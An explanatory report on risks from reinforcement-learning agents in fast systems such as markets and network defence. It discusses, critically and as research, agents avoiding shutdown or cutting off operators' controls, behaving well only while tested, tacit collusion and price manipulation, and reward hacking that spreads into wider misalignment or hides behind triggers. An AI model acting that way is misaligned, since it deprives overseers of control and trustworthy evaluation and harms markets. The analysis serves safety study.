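# Risks from reinforcement learning agents acting over long horizons in fast, high-stakes systems

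## Reinforcement learning agents and the fast systems they act in

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Engineers have used it to play Go and video games, cool data centres and trade shares. Some RL agents work in systems that move faster than people can respond, especially financial markets and computer networks, where a mistake can quickly spread through many trades or machines. The concern is that such an agent could do serious harm over a long series of decisions before anyone stops it. How serious this concern is depends on what "long" and "fast" mean for a particular agent, and on whether the software learned its behaviour, since much of the automation in markets and networks follows rules that people wrote.

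### How an agent learns

An RL agent works in a loop. It receives an observation of its environment and takes an action. The environment changes, and the agent receives a new observation and a reward, a number that scores how well things are going. The policy is the rule that turns each observation into an action, and training adjusts the policy to increase total reward over time. *The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby, 2021) explains that the reward function specifies how good an action was but not what the right action would have been, so the agent has to discover that by trying things. The word "agent" doesn't imply awareness or responsibility, only that the human designer doesn't choose the actions directly.

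Rewards are useful because they let designers set a goal without knowing how to reach it. But a reward may be misspecified, so that the agent can earn it through behaviour nobody wanted. For example, a network-defence agent that loses points for each infected machine and nothing else could score very well by disconnecting every machine in the building.

Q-learning, a classic RL algorithm, shows the mechanics. The agent keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each pairing of a situation s and an action a. The entry estimates the total future reward from taking that action and choosing well afterwards. After each step the agent compares the entry with what happened, namely the reward r it received plus the best entry for the new situation s′, and moves the entry part of the way towards that figure:

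Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

α is the step size and γ is the discount factor, which the section on planning below defines. If α = 0.1, γ = 0.9, the current entry is 10, the reward is 2 and the best next entry is 12, then the target is 2 + 0.9 × 12 = 12.8 and the entry rises to 10.28. Each update uses information from only one step ahead, but over many thousands of updates the value of distant consequences spreads back through the table. When there are too many situations for a table, engineers use a neural network to estimate the entries, which is called deep RL. Interest in it grew quickly after DeepMind's DQN program learned to play Atari games from only the screen and the score.

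After training, engineers can freeze the policy or let it keep learning once deployed. A frozen policy performs poorly when its environment changes, while continued learning can let it adapt, possibly faster than its overseers can follow. Whittlestone and colleagues expected most high-impact uses to need some continued learning.

### Language models as RL agents

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, then apply RL. In the early form, RL from human feedback, people compare the model's answers and their preferences supply the reward. Such training often treats each response as a separate event, as *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) points out, so one answer does not affect what the model faces in the next. DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, later showed that large-scale RL could greatly improve reasoning,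 but that work also mostly concerned single answers, according to *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026).

The newer practice is to reward a whole sequence of steps. The model searches the web, runs code, reads the error message and tries again, and the reward depends on how the sequence turns out. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes the model as a learnable policy inside a loop of decisions. This is the same framework used for a Q-learning table, with a tool's output as the observation and the next command as the action. The hard part is credit assignment, which means working out which steps deserve credit for the result. If an agent takes 200 steps and receives one reward at the end, the training algorithm has little information about whether step 40 helped. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) identifies credit assignment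 as especially important when tasks are long and rewards are sparse.

A language-model agent usually needs seconds to produce an action, which is faster than a human analyst but far slower than a trading program that reacts in microseconds. Evidence about one kind of agent may therefore have little bearing on the other.

### How far ahead an agent plans

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with one now. The agent's objective is the sum

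r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

A reward delayed by ten steps keeps about 35% of its value when the discount factor γ is 0.9, and 99% when γ is 0.999. *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (Tallec, Blier and Ollivier, 2019) uses the common rule of thumb that the planning horizon is about 1/(1−γ) steps, or 1,000 steps at γ = 0.999. Rewards beyond that horizon still count, since a reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon more strictly, as the number of steps that takes in all but a chosen fraction of the total weight. If that fraction is 1%, the horizon at γ = 0.999 is roughly 4,600 steps.

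Steps are not seconds, however. The same γ reaches very different distances in clock time depending on how often the agent acts:

| Time between actions | γ = 0.99 (100 steps) | γ = 0.999 (1,000 steps) | γ = 0.9999 (10,000 steps) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 millisecond | 0.1 seconds | 1 second | 10 seconds |
| 1 second | 1 min 40 s | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| 1 hour | 4 days | 6 weeks | 14 months |
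| 1 day | 100 days | 2.7 years | 27 years |

Changing the discount factor γ can change an agent's behaviour even when every reward stays the same. In a toy problem from *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent chooses between two branches, and the right-hand branch gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. Its discounted value is 50γ − 50γ², which is 12.5 at γ = 0.5 but only about 0.5 at γ = 0.99. The agent takes that branch at middling values of γ, where the gain counts for much more than the later loss, and avoids it at very low and very high values. Interconnects' *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems*, a summary of a policy paper on RL, lists the choice of horizon among the main design risks for a similar reason, since some horizons can lead an agent to shift harms onto others.

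Making an agent act more often shortens the physical time it plans over unless engineers raise its discount factor, γ, to compensate. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), a paper on controlling a simulated engine, fixes the horizon in physical time and sets γ to one minus the action interval divided by the horizon. An agent that acts every millisecond and plans over a 6.5-hour trading day must look 23.4 million steps ahead, so this formula gives a γ of about 0.99999996.

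Values that close to 1 are legitimate in engineering. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) interprets γ as the chance that a process survives each step, and calculates that a plant with hourly decisions and a 70% chance of lasting 20 years implies a γ of about 0.999998. But an agent that is both very fast and very far-sighted is hard to train with standard deep Q-learning. Tallec and colleagues proved that as the time step shrinks, so does the effect of any one action on the total return, until errors in the estimates obscure the differences between actions. In their experiments, the method's performance collapsed at small time steps. A variant they built performed much better, and they left open whether other families of algorithm have the problem.

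### What "long" can mean

An agent's planning horizon is how far ahead its objective extends, while its deployment duration is how long it runs without a reset or review. The two can differ enormously. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021) analyses a Q-learning agent that plans over a fixed horizon but runs for many times longer. The number of decisions an agent makes is a third quantity, because it also depends on the agent's speed.

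An agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.999 plans about 1,000 decisions ahead. If it acts every millisecond, it plans about a second ahead and makes 23.4 million decisions in a trading day. If it acts once a day, it plans nearly three years ahead and makes 365 decisions in a year. With a one-in-a-million chance of a bad failure per decision, the fast agent would fail about 23 times a day and the slow one about once in 2,700 years. The fast agent would fail more often because it makes more decisions, even though its planning horizon is much shorter.

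METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses "time horizon" differently, to mean the length of task (measured by how long a human expert takes) that a model completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure. They estimated that the leading models of the day had a time horizon of around 50 minutes and that this had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that capabilities were still rising fast and becoming harder to measure. METR's update added tasks that take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains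 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The figure measures task difficulty, and METR says explicitly that it does not measure how long an agent can run unattended. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. METR counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and by the same logic, 23 million trading decisions do not amount to a long task.

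The time-horizon figure itself also has limits. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Progress also looks weaker where success is hard to check. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America also reported. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the measure is more relevant to network defence than to trading. It is also based on a 50% success rate, which is very low for any system in which one failure does serious damage.

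### Electronic markets

An electronic exchange keeps an order book, a running list of offers to buy and sell at stated prices. A trader can post an offer and wait (a limit order) or take the best price already there (a market order). The exchange ranks offers by price and then by time of arrival. The gap between the best buying and selling prices is the spread, which market makers earn by offering both to buy and to sell. By the late 2000s, high-frequency trading firms had taken over market making on most venues (Aldridge, 2026, *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*).

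Liquidity is a market's capacity to absorb trades without much change in price. Suppose sellers offer 500 shares at $10.00, 300 at $10.02 and 1,000 at $10.10. An order to buy 1,000 shares uses up the first two lots and part of the third, which raises the lowest price on offer from $10.00 to $10.10. This rise is called price impact. Other programs may trade on the new price, so an agent that trades in large amounts helps create the data it sees next.

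Faster traders have an advantage because the exchange processes each order the instant it arrives. When news changes what a share is worth, every posted offer is immediately out of date, and traders race to trade at the old price. Aldridge cites message records from the London Stock Exchange in which such races are frequent and last microseconds. The stakes are high because of the money involved and because liquidity can disappear. A market maker who fears trading against someone better informed will widen the spread or withdraw. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, liquidity disappeared as prices fell.

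### Defended networks

A computer network connects hosts, such as laptops and servers, so that they can exchange data. Monitoring software raises an alert when it detects something suspicious, such as a login at an odd hour or a program encrypting files in bulk. Many alerts are false. The defender can investigate, kill a process, isolate the host by cutting its connections, or restore it from a clean copy.

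In autonomous cyber defence, software chooses how to respond to an intrusion without waiting for a person. Isolating a host keeps an intruder from reaching the next machine but also halts the host's work. Restoring a host can remove the intruder, but also recent data and evidence of how the break-in happened. The defender rarely sees the intruder directly and has to infer from alerts which hosts are compromised.

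Attackers automate too, and a self-spreading program can try neighbouring machines within seconds, at any hour. This is slower than trading on an exchange, and restoring a server may take minutes or hours, but an attack can still spread faster than a night shift can work through a long queue of alerts. If the machines hold a hospital's records or run a power company's controls, a wrong response can cause the same outage as the attack.

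### Learned policies and written rules

Automation in both settings is much older than deep RL. A conventional trading algorithm might split an order for 100,000 shares into equal slices across the day. A scripted response might isolate any host that contacts an address on a blocklist. Such programs can be elaborate, and some use forecasts from a machine-learning model, but a person writes the rules for acting on those forecasts. In an RL system, training determines how the system acts on its inputs. Whittlestone and colleagues name J.P. Morgan's electronic trading system, LOXM, as an early practical use of RL.

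Rule-based programs and learned policies fail differently. When a written rule misfires, either its author made an error or conditions arose that the author had not foreseen, and an engineer can usually find the line responsible. A learned policy can misbehave even when all of its code is correct, because the fault lies in the reward or the training experience, and an engineer cannot trace it to a particular line in a neural network's weights. But a rule-based program can lose money as quickly as a learned one. An accident with conventional software is therefore good evidence of how fast harm spreads through a market or a network, but weak evidence of whether learning makes harm more likely.

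### People in and on the loop

A human in the loop approves each action before it takes effect, while a human on the loop watches the agent act by itself and can step in. Approving each action suits a system that recommends a handful of decisions a day, but it cannot work for an agent that acts every millisecond. Even if approval took only one second, the agent would run at a thousandth of its speed and lose the advantage that justified building it.

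Human monitoring also has limits. Whittlestone and colleagues give the example of an RL system that constantly adjusts a building's energy use, making too many small decisions for anyone to practically review, even afterwards. Designers could build in a threshold at which the system switches off and alerts someone, but the researchers leave open whether that counts as sufficient oversight. The problem is worse in a market, where an agent that acts every millisecond would take 10,000 further actions in the ten seconds a supervisor might need to notice a problem and shut it down.

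## Theoretical arguments that long planning horizons add risk

An agent that acts every millisecond is hard to supervise no matter how far ahead it plans. Several researchers argue that planning far ahead adds a separate danger, because a far-sighted agent can benefit from actions a short-sighted one would reject, such as accepting a loss now to gain control later. Their arguments come from computer science, philosophy and central banking, and some depend on a long horizon much more than others.

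### Choosing a horizon

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, a 2022 white paper by Gilbert and others that Interconnects summarises, warns that some horizons shift harms onto others. The argument against short horizons is that an agent gives almost no weight to consequences far beyond its horizon, and some actions bring benefits early and harms late. Training will therefore favour those actions, and someone else may have to bear the harms.

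An agent with a long planning horizon counts distant gains, so plans that begin with a loss can become worthwhile to it. Designers cannot check every plan, because an agent with five possible actions at each step has about 10 million sequences of ten steps and about 95 trillion of twenty.

Suppose a trading agent has two plans available. The first earns 1 point now and costs 3 points 500 steps later, because it builds up a position that the agent must eventually sell at a loss. The second costs 1 point now, spent on pushing a price up, and earns 1.5 points 100 steps later, after other traders have followed. Their discounted values are:

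| Plan | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain 1 now, lose 3 after 500 steps | +0.98 | −0.82 |
| Lose 1 now, gain 1.5 after 100 steps | −0.45 | +0.36 |

A short-sighted agent chooses the plan that runs up hidden losses and rejects the plan that manipulates prices. Raising the discount factor γ reverses both choices, so a designer who raises it to prevent hidden losses also gives the agent a reason to manipulate prices.

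One objection is that a short horizon is harmless if the designer penalises the agent for delayed harms at the moment it acts. This works only for harms the designer can predict. A longer horizon may not help with unforeseen harms either, since harm to other people might never enter the agent's reward. Interconnects uses the term "exogenous feedback" for an optimised system's effects on systems outside its own domain. The horizon is a real design risk, but this argument doesn't show that longer horizons are generally worse. The danger is a mismatch between the horizon, the reward and the time at which consequences arrive.

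### The power-seeking theorem

A more general argument starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal. For example, staying switched on usually helps an agent achieve its goal, whatever that goal is. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized this idea mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

They work with Markov decision processes, which are simplified environments made up of states, actions that move the agent between states, and a reward for each state. An optimal policy is one that earns the highest possible discounted total. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

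POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

V\*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can expect from s, with later rewards discounted by γ. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent can't control it. The factor in front keeps power from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. A switched-off agent stays in one state, so its power is 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can move between two states and stay in the better one has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

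A toy example with three rewarded states shows how having options can favour staying on. From its starting point, an agent can move to Off, where it remains for ever, or to A. From A it can stay put or go on to B, where it also remains. The rewards 0, 1 and 2 can be assigned to Off, A and B in six ways. When the discount factor γ is close to 0, the agent compares only Off and A, and switching off is optimal in three of the six cases. When γ is above 1/2, switching off is optimal in only two. The case that changes has rewards of 0 for A, 1 for Off and 2 for B. Switching off then gives a discounted return of 1/(1−γ), and going through A to B gives 2γ/(1−γ), which is larger once γ exceeds 1/2.

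The required γ rises with the distance to the reward. Suppose that Off gives 9 points per step and B gives 10, but the agent gets no reward during the 100 steps it takes to reach B. It should stay on only if γ exceeds about 0.99895, a planning horizon of roughly 950 steps.

Turner and colleagues proved general versions of this. One result concerns all the ways to shuffle any reward function's rewards among the states. If one action leads to a set of options that contains a copy of another action's options, then, under certain conditions, the first action is optimal in at least as many of the shuffles as the second. This holds for every γ, but it needs symmetries that few environments have. A more widely applicable result covers γ = 1, where only the long-run average reward matters. Optimal policies then tend to avoid any single state that they could never leave, and designers often represent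 shutdown as such a state. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions make it optimal not to die immediately, even though most of them are nothing like the game's score.

The original proof showed that at least half of the shuffles in a toy environment favour avoiding shutdown. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) later raised that figure to at least three-quarters. They suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

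The link to long horizons is weaker than these results may suggest. Turner and colleagues proved that power changes smoothly as γ approaches 1, but they left connecting what is optimal at γ = 1 with what is optimal just below it to future work. Their claim that far-sighted agents will gather resources at the expense of others is explicitly a conjecture. Moving to a state with more power is also not always more likely to be optimal. In one of their examples, an agent can move to a state with power 3/4 or to one with power 2/3, and moving to the lower-power state is optimal twice as often because the other move is usually a detour.

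### Why the theorem may not describe trained agents

The theorem is about optimal policies, which training rarely produces. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this and show why it matters with an example of an agent choosing between two branches. The left branch has two endings that are easy to reach. The right branch has three, but two of them each require one particular action out of an astronomically large number. An optimal agent has more power on the right because it can reach all three endings. What a trained agent can exploit depends on what it found in training, and it would almost never find the two hidden endings, so in practice it has more power on the left.

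Turner and Tadepalli replied to this objection by extending the analysis to many kinds of decision-maker, including ones that choose at random and ones that learn by interacting with their environment. In 2023, however, Turner added a note to his earlier post on the theorem, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling the theorem correct in its narrow claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected to its unrealistic picture of what a reward function does. Training uses reward to adjust a policy, and the finished policy may not have anything like the aim of maximising that reward. His objection is weaker for a small Q-learning agent, which picks the action with the highest estimated value at every step, than for a large language model whose training included some RL.

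Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to claims about "most" reward functions because we learn little about any particular agent by counting shuffled ones. He imagines that he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it does not follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Turner and colleagues partly agree, since designers usually try to write a good reward function rather than draw one at random, but they reply that it may still be hard to find one that gives no bad incentives.

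Thorstad also shows that the count depends heavily on how the modeller represents the environment. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. Defenders of the theorem could reply in two ways, both of which remove most of the original worry. They could accept the result, which would give us an easy way to keep agents out of trouble. Or they could say that a sensible agent would see Dreamland as little different from being switched off, but then the number of states was never a good guide to behaviour.

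Thorstad's remaining objection is that avoiding shutdown falls far short of permanently disempowering humanity, the outcome that concerns him, and the theorem does not show that one leads to the other. In a fast system, though, an agent could do harm with much less. If it stayed on for ten minutes after its operators tried to stop it, it could lose a fortune even if it had no wider goals.

Whether an agent could avoid being shut down depends on the actions available to it. A trading agent that can only submit and cancel orders cannot affect its own off switch, but a network-defence agent that can isolate any host might be able to cut off the machine its operators use to control it. Designers can prevent this by putting that machine out of the agent's reach, which seems a better use of the theorem than trying to estimate how many reward functions favour survival.

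### Agents that developers may be unable to test

Power-seeking would matter less if developers could reliably detect it before deployment. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (Cohen et al., *Science*, 2024) argues that safe and informative testing may be impossible for sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and proposes that governments restrict the development of such agents. It defines a long-term planning agent as one that chooses plans according to how well it expects them to serve a goal over a long period.

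One argument is that an agent that maximises reward has an incentive to escape human control if it gets the chance, because it does better if nobody can withhold the reward. A capable agent may also recognise when it is being tested and behave well until the test is over. Testers therefore cannot learn what the agent would do with a real chance to escape unless they give it one, which is dangerous.

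The premise about escaping control is close to the power-seeking theorem and shares its weaknesses. It is most plausible for an agent that actually plans to maximise reward and can interfere with its overseers. Many trading agents have no way to interfere, and it is uncertain how many trained language models plan to maximise reward.

A long horizon matters most for the premise about behaving well during tests. Suppose an agent can take 10 points by misbehaving in a test, or wait and collect 100 points by misbehaving 1,000 steps later. At γ = 0.99 the later reward is worth 0.004 points now, so the agent misbehaves at once and its developers catch it. At γ = 0.999 the later reward is worth about 37 points, so the agent waits. But waiting helps the agent only if it can tell that it is in a test. A policy that sees only prices and order sizes may have no clues, while a language-model agent has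 many in the file names, dates and instructions it reads.

The dilemma at the end of the argument omits some intermediate options. Developers can test weaker versions of an agent, build fake escape routes, examine the network's internal workings, or deploy the agent on a small scale under close watch. None of these methods is conclusive, and a capable enough agent might recognise that an escape route is fake. Still, the argument is more convincing as a warning about relying on observed behaviour than as proof that no evidence could be enough.

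Tests can also fail because they leave out the conditions that cause trouble. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than once per million decisions, engineers need to see about 3 million decisions without a failure. An agent that acts every millisecond makes that many in 50 minutes, while one that acts once a day would need about 8,200 years. Speed therefore makes everyday failures easier to find, but it does not make market crashes or new kinds of cyberattack more frequent. An agent could pass billions of ordinary trials without being tested in such events.

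### Val and Flo

That worry about rare events is central to the best-known version of the argument about financial markets. In his speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024), an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, described two imaginary traders built on deep neural networks. He stressed that they were possible future systems and that he saw nothing like them in the market at the time.

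The first, Val, estimates what an asset is really worth and trades when the price differs. Its developers train it on historical prices and economic data, add limits on risk, and fine-tune it with RL from human feedback. In calm conditions Val outperforms human traders, so investors move their money to it and similar programs, and the human traders leave. Prices become more accurate. But the remaining programs tend to use similar models and data, and as more money goes into the same opportunities, firms have to borrow more to maintain their returns. If an event occurs that the programs have not learned to handle, they may all sell at once.

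Hall gives two reasons to expect trouble when that happens. The first is that neural networks can be brittle. In one experiment, changes to a picture of a panda that were too small for people to see led an image classifier to label it a gibbon with great confidence. A tiny change in prices might similarly turn a trading signal from "buy" to "strong sell". The second is the near-collapse of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with Nobel prize-winning founders, after Russia's 1998 financial crisis. The fund is a good precedent for crowded, heavily indebted trading by very clever people, but it is also evidence that this kind of failure needs neither RL nor a long planning horizon.

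The weakest premise is that the programs will end up alike. Hall accepts that they could differ if firms trained them on different data or to perform over different periods, and he thinks AI might make the market more diverse at first. He expects AI to make it less diverse eventually, but he calls this an intuition. He reasons that once firms agree on the best design, nobody will have a financial reason to fund the alternatives.

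Flo, the second trader, pays less attention to what an asset is worth and more to what other traders are about to do. Other agents respond to its actions as it learns, which creates two dangers that do depend on its planning horizon.

Longer planning horizons can make tacit collusion more rewarding. Suppose two traders each earn 3 points a round while both hold back from competing hard. Either could earn 5 points once by undercutting the other, but both would then earn 1 point a round forever. If the traders discount future rewards by a factor γ per round, where a higher γ means a longer horizon, holding back is worth 3/(1−γ) and undercutting is worth 5 + γ/(1−γ). Holding back is better whenever γ is above 1/2. This is a standard result in game theory, and the traders don't need to agree or communicate. Hall cites simulations in which trading agents learned to behave in a similar way.

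Flo could also learn to make a crisis worse. If it profits from sudden swings in supply and demand, and its own trades can make those swings larger, then training it to maximise profit could reward it for amplifying a shock. This is the second plan in the table above, in which the agent pays to move a price and profits later. Hall adds that the tendency could appear only when a shock arrived.

Human traders have the same incentive, as Hall acknowledges, and rules against market abuse exist to restrain them. Flo would differ because it could adopt the strategy without anyone intending it or being able to find it in the network. A weakness in Hall's argument is that Flo might struggle to learn the strategy. An agent learning from live trading would see very few severe shocks, and it would have to work out which of its many earlier orders had made each one worse. It could practise on thousands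 of simulated crises, but what it learned would reflect the simulator designers' assumptions about how other traders behave in a panic. Flo could more plausibly learn to amplify small, frequent disturbances, which would give it plenty of practice, than a once-in-a-decade crash.

According to Les Commons (2025), in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*, Hall told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point, though he named herding and closer links between important markets as possible risks.

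In November 2026 he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity provision, as Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. The first two warnings are Flo's two dangers from 2024. Liquidity is more prominent than in the earlier speech, which treated it mainly as something that suffered when simulated traders colluded.

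That month, the Financial Policy Committee as a whole considered what might happen when many AI agents respond to similar information or interact across different institutions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). This was part of its assessment of financial stability, so the concern is now in the committee's official work and not only in one member's thought experiment, though the warnings are still about what such agents could do.

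### Whether training instils unintended aims

The cases of Flo and the untestable agent both assume that training can give an agent aims its designers did not want. Simple systems provide many examples. Thorstad collects several, including the following three, none of which requires much planning. One agent lost points for tomatoes it could see were unwatered, so it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another was rewarded for the height of a red block's top when it let go, and it stood the block on end instead of stacking it. A third learned to open chests with keys, but it came to value the keys themselves and collected them while ignoring the chests.

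Thorstad doubts that such mistakes carry over to more capable systems, because language models understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it said no, for sensible moral reasons. But a model's answer to an ethical question is weak evidence of how it will act after RL training that rewards something else.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) provides a more direct test using reward hacking, in which a model exploits a misspecified reward, for example by making a program pass its checks without solving the problem. The researchers trained language models with RL and measured their behaviour on separate tests of misalignment. Misalignment rose clearly at about the point where a model began to hack, so the bad behaviour had spread beyond the shortcut that training rewarded. Models that never learned to hack showed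 no such rise.

The researchers then tried two ways of stopping the spread. The first was inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions present hacking as acceptable so that the model does not learn it as misconduct. Models trained this way still hacked, but their misalignment scores were very close to those of models that had never hacked. The second was to train a model beforehand on artificial documents which taught that hacking is compatible with good behaviour. The model adopted this belief by every measure the researchers used, stating it when asked, defending it in debate and approving of its own hacks. However, this method did not prevent the wider misalignment.

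Inoculation prompting worked, which suggests that the spread depends on the context in which a model learns to hack, not just on the hacking. The documents failed, which counts against Thorstad's use of GPT-4o's answers, since a model can state a belief sincerely, as far as anyone can measure, without that belief controlling what it learns from RL.

It is also unclear whether inoculation removes the problem completely. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide this kind of misalignment behind contextual triggers, so that the model behaves well until its input contains a particular cue. This strengthens the conclusion about testing that Cohen and colleagues reached in their *Science* article, but for a different reason. A model with a hidden trigger can pass a test because the test did not contain the cue, then misbehave later without any long-term plan to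 deceive.

These experiments support the premise that RL can instil unintended behaviour, at least in language models. They give much less support to the claim that a long horizon makes it worse, because they compare models that hack with models that do not, which does not show the effect of the planning horizon. They also have limited relevance to the fastest agents. A small neural network that turns prices into orders has no general concept of misconduct that could spread from one task to another. A language-model agent defending a computer network might have one, and it could also have access to the controls its operators would use to stop it.

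## How long people need to notice and stop a fast agent

Even if an agent never touches its operators' controls, they need time to use them. Intervention time runs from the start of the harmful behaviour until it stops, and it includes noticing the problem, deciding what to do and doing it. If an agent causes losses at a steady rate,

loss before the stop ≈ loss rate × intervention time

Suppose a faulty trading agent sends 1,000 orders a second and loses $5 on each. It loses $450,000 if a person takes 90 seconds to stop it, but $250 if an automatic limit stops it in 50 milliseconds. Halving the size of each order reduces the loss as much as halving the response time.

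The formula underestimates harm that spreads. If a self-spreading program starts on one machine and doubles its reach every five minutes, it will have infected 8 machines after 15 minutes and 64 after 30. Stopping it at 15 minutes instead of 30 therefore prevents seven-eighths of the infections.

When harm comes in a fast burst, as in the trading example, it is large and obvious within seconds, so the outcome depends mostly on how quickly people react. Even then, people may struggle to work out what to switch off, as happened at Knight Capital, a US trading firm whose faulty software kept trading for about 45 minutes in 2012. When harm builds up slowly, each action looks normal, so people have no reason to use a kill switch until someone spots the pattern.

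### How long a small bias takes to show

Spotting slow accumulation is partly a statistical problem. Suppose the profit on each of an agent's trades varies randomly with a standard deviation of σ, and a fault lowers the average by a tenth of σ. The average of n independent trades has a standard error of σ/√n. For the fault to stand out from chance at three standard errors, a fairly strict threshold,

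0.1σ = 3σ/√n, so √n = 30 and n = 900.

A bias one-tenth as large needs a hundred times as many observations. How long that takes depends on how often they arrive:

| Observations arrive | Bias of 0.1σ (900 needed) | Bias of 0.01σ (90,000 needed) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten a second | 90 seconds | 2.5 hours |
| One a minute | 15 hours | 2 months |
| One a day | 2.5 years | 246 years |
| One a month | 75 years | 7,500 years |

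These times are optimistic. After 900 observations, there is only a 50% chance that the fault has crossed the threshold, and an 80% chance takes about 1,475. Trades made moments apart in the same share also tend to win or lose together, so 900 of them may provide much less information than 900 independent trades. The calculation also assumes that engineers know what normal performance looks like, which is harder to establish if the agent keeps learning or the market changes.

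Smaller faults can also cost more before anyone detects them. If σ is $50, a bias of 0.1σ costs $5 a trade, or $4,500 over the 900 trades it takes to detect. A bias of 50 cents a trade takes 90,000 trades to detect and costs $45,000 by then.

### Taking over from an automated car

Much of the experimental evidence on people taking over from automation comes from self-driving cars that ask the driver to take control when they meet a situation they cannot handle. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on how long this takes. They cite an analysis of 520 takeover cases in which drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds after the request to make their first deliberate input, though the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some drivers take far longer than average, so a car designed around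 the average would give them too little time.

Drivers need time to act after they regain control. Researchers recommend warning times of 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculated that these leave an average of 6 seconds beyond a takeover time of 2.65 seconds, so most of the warning time is for what the driver does after taking over.

People also take longer to respond when they have more time. Each extra second of warning lengthens drivers' takeover time by 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, according to meta-analyses cited in *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021). A faster response isn't necessarily a better one. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites one study in which drivers reacted fastest with 3 seconds of warning but most safely with 7, and another in which they understood the situation best with 16 to 30 seconds.

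Real cars may give much less warning than that. In road tests described in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars alerted the driver only about half a second before leaving their lane.

Harm can continue even after a person takes control. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. In 2,031 of them, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when its driving assistance switched off. They measured the safety margin as time to collision, which is how long the cars would take to collide at their current speeds. In 78.5% of these cases, the lowest margin in the five seconds after the assistance switched off was smaller than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average margin reached its minimum about 1.2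 seconds after the assistance switched off. Taking over didn't necessarily make matters worse, because a closing gap keeps closing until the brakes take effect. A trading firm has a similar problem when it halts an agent but still holds the shares the agent bought.

At the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, the faulty trading agent would lose $13,600, and at 19.79 seconds it would lose almost $99,000. Real supervisors would probably be slower. Pressing a kill switch is easier than steering out of danger, but the supervisor first has to decide to press it. A driver can usually see the hazard and has practised braking thousands of times, while someone watching a trading agent's profits fall has to work out whether the agent, its data or the market is responsible.

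### Watching for rare failures

Most takeover experiments begin with an alert, but a person on the loop may have to notice the problem unaided. Psychologists call the ability to keep watching for rare signals vigilance. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces its experimental study to Norman Mackworth, who found in the 1940s that people watching for occasional targets missed noticeably more of them after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance could reduce or eliminate the decline, but urging them to pay attention had no effect.

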